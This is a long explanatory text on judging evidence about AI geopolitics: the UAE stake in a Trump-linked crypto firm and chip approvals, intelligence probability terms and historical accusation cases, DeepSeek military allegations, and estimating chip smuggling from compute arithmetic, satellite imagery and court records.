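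Many outlets carried the story, but most of its details come from the Journal, so their reports count as one source. Bloomberg News, Polskie Radio, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) all credit the Journal. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH, does too, and adds that the newspaper had reviewed undisclosed corporate documents. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the sale to Fortune (Weiss, 2026). The company had little to gain from confirming an embarrassing story, so its confirmation is stronger evidence than any number of retellings.

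Details changed as other outlets repeated the story. Polskie Radio reported that the United States had approved the export of 500,000 processors, while Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm* gave the figure as 500,000 a year, which would come to two million over a four-year presidential term. We can't tell from either report which figure is right, and a reader who needs the number would do better to look for the American or Emirati announcement.

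The Jerusalem Post summarised what the documents contained about Tahnoon's role, then added that he was "reportedly" trying to gain access to American chips. As the other outlets describe them, the documents cover the sale, the price and where the money went, so they don't appear to prove that claim. A contract showing that Tahnoon's side bought shares does not show why the US government later approved the chips.

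Crypto News Australia also reports that the deal gave seats on World Liberty's board to executives of G42, an Emirati AI company for which Tahnoon wanted chips. If that is correct, people with an interest in the approval were also helping to run the president's family business, which would have made it easy for them to arrange an exchange. But Tahnoon oversees so much Emirati investment that his name would also turn up in many deals unrelated to chips.

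According to Weiss, Trump has repeatedly said that his crypto businesses pose no conflicts of interest. Three claims are at issue: that the sale took place, that Trump knew of it when he approved the chips, and that he approved them because of it. The company has admitted the first, and Trump's general denial does not directly address the other two. His denial is also less convincing than a denial of an exchange would be, because a conflict of interest exists when an official's private finances could influence a public decision, even if they do not. The president's family had taken money from a man who was asking the president's government for chips, which is a conflict whether or not anyone made a bargain.

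### How often would the dates match by chance?

The argument that the approval was given in exchange for the contract relies heavily on the approval coming about four months later. The strength of that argument depends on how often Washington would have made a decision in the UAE's favour within four months anyway.

Suppose that such decisions come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt), so the chance in four months is 1 − e^(−r/3). Suppose also that if there was an exchange, the favour would follow within four months 80% of the time. The table starts from a 10% probability of an exchange. All these figures are illustrative.

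| Favourable decisions per year without an exchange | Chance of at least one within four months | Likelihood ratio of the timing | Probability of an exchange, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 15% | 5.2 | 37% |
| One | 28% | 2.8 | 24% |
| Two | 49% | 1.6 | 15% |

The right row depends on which decisions would have made the reader suspicious. Someone who counts only decisions about AI chips might use the first row, since Tahnoon had failed to get the chips before. But if an arms sale or a tariff cut in May 2025 would have looked just as suspicious, those decisions belong in the count too. The UAE is a close American partner with a lot of business in Washington, so one or two such decisions a year seems a reasonable estimate. At that rate, a coincidence like this would occur between a quarter and half of the time without any exchange.

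The true chance may be higher, because Trump's victory could have caused both the investment and the change in chip policy without the first causing the second. Investors have most reason to buy into a president's family business just before he takes office, and new administrations often reverse their predecessors' policies in their first months.

A payment four months after the approval would also have looked suspicious, because it could have been a reward. At a rate of one decision a year, counting both orders raises the chance of a coincidence from 28% to 49%. Coincidences also become more likely as the number of countries grows. If people close to ten governments had invested in the family's businesses, and each government had a 28% chance of making a favourable decision within four months, we would expect about three such coincidences even if no investment was made in exchange for a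 decision.

The timing is still some evidence of an exchange. Even in the middle row, it more than doubles the probability, though the probability stays below 50% in every row. Stronger evidence would be a message that made the investment conditional on the chips, an instalment due only after the approval, or testimony that someone had overruled security objections to protect the family's deal. Comparing other Gulf states would also help. If a neighbour whose rulers had put no money into Trump businesses got similar access to chips at the same time, the investment would explain less.

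Tahnoon may also have bought the stake in the hope of goodwill, without asking for or receiving a promise. In that case no document or witness could reveal a hidden agreement, because there would be none. The investment could still have influenced the decision on chips.

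## Weighing intelligence claims

Governments often base accusations about AI on intelligence they will not publish. Readers cannot inspect that intelligence, but they can check how a claim is worded, who is making it, and whether anyone outside the government has examined physical evidence.

### What "likely" means

In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate and later ran the CIA's estimates office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent told the story in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he argued for words that convey an exact judgement.

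American intelligence agencies now share a scale for expressing likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
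| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are wide. "Likely" covers chances from slightly better than even to 80%, and something "unlikely" may have a 45% chance of being true. Analysts also use the words loosely. A former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The percentages are therefore safest to apply when a document includes the scale. A politician who says "likely" is probably using the word in its everyday sense.

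Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Two agencies might both think there is a 60% chance that a company holds banned chips, one after reading shipping records and the other after hearing from a single informant. The first should have more confidence, because one new fact is less likely to change its estimate. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers mix them up.

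The rule has not ended the confusion. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), released five years later, found that agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level. As an example of a nonsensical judgement, it gives a low-confidence assessment that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. If the basis for the assessment is that weak, the analyst should not be almost certain.

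An agency's probability already includes the agency's own starting probability, so it is not a likelihood ratio. Evidence that moves an agency from 50% to 70% has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, while evidence that moves it from 20% to 70% has a ratio of about 9.3. Readers who don't know where the agency began cannot tell how strong its secret evidence is, and if they multiply their own odds by the agency's, they may count the same background knowledge twice.

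### Who is making the claim

A published assessment is usually the most careful form of intelligence claim. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives the date of its latest information, 14 March 2026, so readers know it does not reflect anything learned later. Directive 203 directs analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, and consider other explanations.

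Those safeguards depend on analysts feeling free to disagree. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that American intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of firings and revoked security clearances. If so, the absence of a recorded dissent is less reassuring than it used to be.

A politician's summary adds a layer of selection. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia had helped the Chinese AI company DeepSeek improve models that China's military later used, citing documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia's records are a good source on what its engineers did for a customer but a much poorer one on what the Chinese army did afterwards, so the claim about military use needs its own evidence.

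Some of the evidence for a political claim may be secret. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a report on Chinese AI models. The report has a public annex on the company Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified. The existence of the classified annex should barely change a reader's confidence in the report's claims, because a committee could attach one to a strong case or a weak one.

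Claims from an anonymous official are the hardest to check. The official may be passing on the agreed view of several agencies or the opinion of one office that the others reject, and nobody will have to answer for the wording later.

### Competing hypotheses

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Heuer proposed a method for analysts who settle on a favourite explanation too early. He observed that most of the evidence for a favourite usually fits its rivals too. His method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, has eight steps: list the hypotheses, list the evidence, put both in a matrix, delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally, try to disprove each hypothesis, test how far the conclusion depends on a few items, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would change the conclusion.

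Suppose an AI company publishes a model that anyone can download, and intelligence officials say the company works for its country's army. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis at the top of its column is true.

| Evidence | The company helps the army | The army uses the free model without help |
|---|---|---|
| Army tenders mention the model | Consistent (90%) | Consistent (80%) |
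| The company does not comment | Consistent (70%) | Consistent (60%) |
| The army pays another firm to install the model | Inconsistent (20%) | Consistent (50%) |

Heuer advises working across the rows first. The tenders look incriminating but hardly distinguish the two hypotheses, so an analyst could delete that row. The analyst then counts the inconsistent entries in each column, and the hypothesis with the fewest is provisionally the most likely. Here, that is the hypothesis that the army is using the model without help.

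The count can mislead because it leaves out the starting probability. If the three items are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 0.53. A reader who began with an 80% belief that the company helps the army should lower it to 68% and still think it more likely than not. Heuer warned that the matrix should not determine the conclusion, and he allowed analysts to use probabilities instead of ticks and crosses, but the method has no step for starting probabilities.

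*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, received training in it. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the frequency of each fact in each tribe. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The correct answer was the Conda, the tribe with 30%, which had a 46% probability after combining the population shares with the 12 facts.

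Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did 8 of the 24 untrained ones who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about 6 in each group. Only 3 trained analysts used the population figures, compared with 13 untrained ones. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the 12 facts fitted the Conda and the tiny Acanda tribe about equally well, so only the population figures could distinguish them.

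The training did have some benefits. Trained analysts were more likely to consider all 12 facts, and 15 of them checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one in the other group. But 9 of the 25 reached a final answer that did not match their own matrix. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a companion paper on the same experiment, found that the trained group's probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the other group's.

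One objection is that real intelligence does not come with exact frequencies. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, including reports from informants of varying reliability, and asked them whether a gang member or a street artist had made some graffiti. The method again gave no advantage. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people using it treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. In another study, a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning did better, and the share of analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

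These experiments did not test the first step of Heuer's method, thinking of the hypotheses, because the participants received a complete list. Real analysts can fail at that step, and one of the three cases below depended on an explanation that the accusers had not considered.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, which would have meant the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

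The Soviet explanation was possible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, found it plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. But outsiders had not been able to examine patients, records or the site.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson led a team to the city. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. The team also interviewed families and survivors to work out where each victim had been in early April.

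Meselson and colleagues published the result in *Science* in 1994. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They could map the likely daytime locations of 66 patients, and 57 of these were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Beyond that zone, sheep and cows had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on Monday 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

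A trader selling bad meat in one district could also have caused a cluster of victims, but that cluster would be very unlikely to start at a germ laboratory, follow the wind and continue through the villages beyond. The map therefore has a very high likelihood ratio, and it does not depend on any government's honesty.

The leak came from a much larger secret programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, was developing biological weapons. American intelligence had been right about the cause of the outbreak, although early press reports of as many as 1,000 deaths were far too high.

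### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that Soviet allies were using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. The State Department later attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks.

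Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia in which one American university laboratory had found the toxins. A few later samples also tested positive, but the US Army's laboratory and Britain's at Porton Down tested many more and did not confirm the finding.

Scientists then examined the yellow spots and found that they were full of pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to the weapon to help carry the poison. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley offered a simpler explanation, that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in large groups to defecate. The pollen had lost its protein, as it does when bees digest it. In 1984 the two men stood under a shower of bee droppings in Thailand. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977, four years before Haig spoke, for a yellow rain in Jiangsu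 province.

Bees could not explain the refugees' reports of attacks. But an American government team that went to Thailand in 1983 to investigate found that many witnesses repeated what others had told them or changed their accounts when asked again. Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson described these findings in 1987, using declassified papers.

The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and a few analysts still defend it. The Hmong suffered terribly in the war, and nobody can rule out that someone used a chemical against them. But the specific claim that the yellow spots were a Soviet-backed toxin weapon did not hold up.

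### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The National Intelligence University lists this estimate among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. Intelligence services in several other countries, including some whose governments opposed the coming war, also believed Iraq had kept some weapons.

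The public version of the estimate removed many phrases such as "we judge" and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Readers could not see that the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the nuclear claim, or that Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were poorly suited to enriching uranium.

Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that four sources had described mobile biological laboratories. The presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure found that nearly all the information came from one of them, an Iraqi in Germany codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. American analysts could not question him before the war. Another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. Satellite images had shown a wall where Curveball said trucks entered and left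 a building, but analysts speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive them.

The commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, had reported that Iraq destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. A Senate committee found in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. In Britain, the 2004 Butler review criticised the government for dropping the intelligence services' warnings that their evidence was thin.

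Some contrary evidence was public before the invasion. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He also said that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic, and that the tubes were probably for rockets.

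Heuer warns against rejecting deception just because no evidence of it has turned up, since a good deception leaves little. That is sound advice, but in Iraq it made the failure to find weapons seem like no evidence against the theory that they existed. Likelihood ratios limit this problem. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that Iraq had biological weapons, and thought inspectors had a 30% chance of finding nothing if it did and a 95% chance if it did not. Finding nothing should lower the probability to 74%. If the reader also learned that a source whose claims had tripled the odds was a fabricator, dividing the odds by three would lower the probability to about 49%. Someone who insists that Iraq could hide everything 90% of the time will barely change their estimate after the inspections, but should have to explain why Iraq was so good at concealment.

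### What would have separated the three cases

| Check | Sverdlovsk, by 1988 | Yellow rain, by 1984 | Iraq, by March 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the accused given outsiders free access? | No | No, Laos kept UN investigators out | Largely, after years of obstruction |
| Could outsiders test something physical? | No | Yes, and most tests found no toxin | Yes, and inspectors found no stockpiles |
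| Did an innocent explanation predict the details? | Infected meat explained the disease, but officials had published no map of cases | Bee droppings predicted digested pollen | Rockets explained the size of the tubes |
| Did the sources have separate origins? | Partly | Unclear | Powell said so, wrongly |
| Reasonable view at the time | A leak was more likely than not | The toxin claim was probably wrong | Much less certain than officials said |

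A government's refusal to admit investigators does not show that an accusation is true, because secretive governments refuse inspections for many reasons. The Soviet government was hiding a weapons programme when it kept investigators away from Sverdlovsk. Laos also refused access, but the yellow spots alleged to be traces of a toxin weapon there came from bees.

Independent testing was the most useful check. It counted against the accusation in both cases where the accusation was wrong, and readers could have known this within a few years of Haig's speech in one case and before the bombing of Baghdad began in the other. Nobody outside could test anything at Sverdlovsk, so the right response in 1988 was to remain unsure. The decisive evidence was a list of victims and their addresses. The Soviet government had that list and would have gained from publishing it if its account had been true.

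The way the accusers responded to evidence that did not fit their claims was also a warning sign. When pollen turned up in the samples and a wall in the satellite images, officials explained each as another deception by the enemy. Such an explanation is credible only if it leads to a further prediction that someone then confirms.

Trusting a person with a good record would have been less reliable. Meselson was right that "yellow rain" was bee droppings, but for years he was too ready to accept the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Agreement among governments was no better a guide to Iraq's weapons, because intelligence services that share reports can all repeat the same error.

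### DeepSeek and the Chinese army

In June 2025 a senior State Department official made several accusations against DeepSeek in an interview with Reuters. The official spoke on condition of anonymity, according to Arise TV's *DeepSeek Supported China’s Military and Bypassed Export Controls, Says US Official*. Many outlets repeated the accusations, but they all came from this one interview.

The official's central claim was that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's armed forces and spy agencies and "will likely continue" to do so. "Likely" applies only to future support. The official gave no probability or confidence level for the past support and introduced it with "we understand", which does not show whether the official's own intelligence agencies had agreed on it.

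A headline and a summary stated the claim about chips more strongly than the text of the Reuters report. Air Freight News' *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*, a reprint of that report, says in its text that DeepSeek "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips, but its headline says that DeepSeek evaded the controls. An AI-generated summary above NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* says that DeepSeek "uses" the shell companies. The official declined to tell Reuters whether DeepSeek's attempts succeeded, but did say that it had large numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips.

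| Accusation | Public evidence | Reply | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek willingly supports the military | More than 150 mentions in army procurement records, by the official's count | None from DeepSeek | Military use is well supported; willing help is plausible but unproven |
| It obtained restricted chips | None released with the claim | Nvidia said its review showed lawfully acquired H800 chips, not H100s | Disputed |
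| It passes user data to Chinese surveillance | Its privacy policy says it stores data in China | DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy | The state could get access; actual sharing is unproven |

DeepSeek's silence leaves no denial to examine, and many companies would stay silent whether the charge was true or false. Nvidia's reply is specific, but Nvidia had an interest in showing that its chips had not been diverted, and it may not know what a customer bought through intermediaries. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have since found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. That makes evasion by Chinese developers more believable in general but does not confirm a claim about DeepSeek's H100s.

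The procurement records, which TVB News' *US official* (2025) also mentions, are the most useful part of the accusation because others can look for them. Reuters could not verify the count at the time, but in October 2025 it reported finding about a dozen army tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek. This independently supports the claim that the army wants to use the models.

But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an army would mention them in tenders even if it had never spoken to the company. The official anticipated this objection, saying that the support went "above and beyond open-source access", as Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* reports. The public has seen no direct evidence for that part of the accusation. The official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had provided technology services to army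 research institutions. A contract naming the company as the supplier would confirm this, and would be better evidence than more mentions in tenders.

A year later the accusation had some institutional backing. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. DeepSeek was to be listed for supporting the military and intelligence services, according to Morales (2026) in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*. The administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing, so the delay is little evidence that the case was weak.

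The panel's approval is more than one official's opinion, but its members may have relied on the same intelligence as the official in 2025. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability that DeepSeek gave the military direct help. If the official's statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises to 56%. If the panel's approval has a ratio of only 1.5 because of the possible overlap, it then rises to 66%. On the directive's scale, that would be "likely", but with low confidence, because nobody outside the government has been able to test the evidence.

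## Inferring undisclosed behaviour from chips, power and trade records

Large AI projects leave physical and commercial traces, so outsiders can sometimes estimate what a company or government has done without secret intelligence. These estimates are rough, and a method that works well for one question may be useless for another.

### Checking a claim's arithmetic

The cheapest check is whether the numbers in a claim fit together. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that an American official accused in 2025 of having large numbers of banned H100 chips, had already published figures on how it trained its V3 model. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under earlier export rules, and DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 of them. Dividing gives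 the length of the run:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

DeepSeek wrote that the main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU hours and finished in less than two months. Dividing those hours by the 2,048 GPUs it reported using gives about 54 days, so the figures agree.

A company could invent figures that pass this division check, so a better check uses information that DeepSeek did not supply. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for how much computing a model of a given size needs. They predict about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% fewer hours than DeepSeek reported. The predicted cost was about half of DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mainly because DeepSeek assumed a higher price per hour.

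Chip speed also sets a hard limit on how quickly a model can be trained. Dividing 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations by the reported GPU-hours gives about 290 trillion operations a second for each chip. According to *Methodology*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, an H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The H800 has the same top speed but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek's chips would therefore have run at about 15% of their maximum, which is quite achievable. A claim to have finished in a week would have been false, because each chip would have needed to run faster than its maximum.

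None of this shows what other chips DeepSeek had. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, pointed out in testimony to the House science committee that Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China. If DeepSeek had used H100s, saying so would have meant admitting to something illegal under American law. The arithmetic is good evidence that the reported training run was possible, but its likelihood ratio on the question of hidden chips is close to 1, because a company with a second, undisclosed cluster could have published exactly the same figures about the first.

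Evidence that a company could have done what it claims doesn't prove that it did. The newsletter Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* asks whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, as it says it did. If it could, readers have one less reason to doubt Meituan but still don't know which chips it used.

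### Counting chips

Another approach is to count how many chips manufacturers have made, subtract those that known buyers received, and ask where the rest went. But a small error in a large total can exceed the remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted the Nvidia chips owned by the American company Oracle. Its *Changelog* records that this inflated the "Other" category by the equivalent of about a million H100s, or around 5% of the world total. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China.

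Researchers usually estimate smuggling from known cases and black-market sellers. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It put press reports into a probabilistic model, which gives each uncertain quantity a range instead of a single value and calculates the resulting range of totals.

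They also looked at advertisements from Chinese sellers. Server advertisements that mentioned stock offered an average of about 1,200 restricted chips, and the total implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several middlemen may advertise the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025. Because smugglers deal in chips of different speeds, it measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. The central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all AI computing power in China, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

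Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. One started with indictments and news investigations, which alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted from legal supply chains or had disappeared. Two cases accounted for about nine-tenths of these. Epoch AI lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to include undetected smuggling.

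Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters are assumed to have detected. Its central assumption is about 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If about 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China, the total smuggled would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 520,000 at 25%, and 1.3 million at 10%. Epoch AI says that the evidence does not allow a confident choice between 10% and 80%.

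The other method started with the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might have sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a central estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

The two results are close but not independent, because some of the same smuggling cases appear in both lists of evidence. The estimates by different organisations are not independent either. Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese sellers largely from CNAS, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also used the CNAS figure to reach an estimate of 452,000. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

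Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a lot of chips, and the evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong. The evidence about any particular buyer is much weaker. Nor does the smuggling show that the Chinese government has broken an agreement with the United States, because Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips inside China and Beijing has made no public promise to enforce American export controls.

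Comparing totals that are defined differently can create false alarms. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million. The difference of about 800,000 may come from definitions rather than hidden chips. ChinaTalk includes computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, while Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling covers only equipment physically in China. Renting abroad was generally legal when Epoch AI made its estimate.

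Lists of known computing centres undercount because they leave out whatever nobody has been able to confirm. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used such a list to compare countries and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of future construction because they knew too little about its plans.

### Looking at sites from above

Rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, backup generators and a nearby electrical substation help distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for this combination in satellite images, usually after a news report, company announcement or permit has pointed to the area. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, researchers searched one county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

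They then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat:

power of the computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

Dividing a data centre's power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and measured the fans. Their model predicted a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

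Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic for its size. An outsider would struggle to repeat their work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

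A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what the method can do in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows it from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. By June 2025, coloured smears in the image showed that some cooling fans on one building were turning, which meant it was running. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane was still over it. By May its fans were turning and there were cars outside. A third building was running by August, and Epoch AI estimated that the whole site was using 170 megawatts for computing and had as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

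These images would have refuted a claim by Huawei that the site was already fully built, but they are much less useful for checking which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are Huawei's own Ascends, based on who owns the site and which chips were available. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 170 megawatts could run about 130,000 H100s, so a site full of smuggled Nvidia chips could have over 50% more computing power than one full of Ascends and look the same from above.

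Horinger was also never a secret, since construction began with an official ceremony. Finding a site that nobody has announced is harder. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that its researchers have not studied yet. It is also often unclear who uses a site, because companies rent computing power from one another under private contracts.

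Power records work best for the largest projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that the world had about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check one by one. But at 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have used less than 3 megawatts. These methods will therefore probably reveal a giant new computing complex, but not necessarily the training of one capable model. Analysts also need to watch more sites over time, because each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did a year earlier.

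### Customs, court and company records

Court records contain the most detailed evidence of smuggling. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Investigators had false shipping papers and records of more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. In the wider investigation, the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash.

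The plea and the payments are strong evidence that the smuggling happened. The amount is harder to establish, because "exported or tried to export" includes chips that never arrived. The $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips at about $25,000 each, the price in several other cases on Epoch AI's list. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, so converting the full dollar figure into chips in China would overstate the quantity more than threefold.

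The two other men charged in the investigation had not pleaded guilty when the department announced the case in December 2025, so the claims about them were still allegations. A later guilty plea can strengthen such claims. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting American servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

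Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Epoch AI allows for anywhere from half to all of them. It quotes prosecutors who said the company could not have stored or used the quantity it was buying. Outsiders can sometimes look for such a mismatch too, by comparing a company's purchases with the size of its data centres.

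Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI. Some of the other 50,000 may have gone to China, but others may have been in storage or on their way to a new building. Epoch AI's estimate therefore allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

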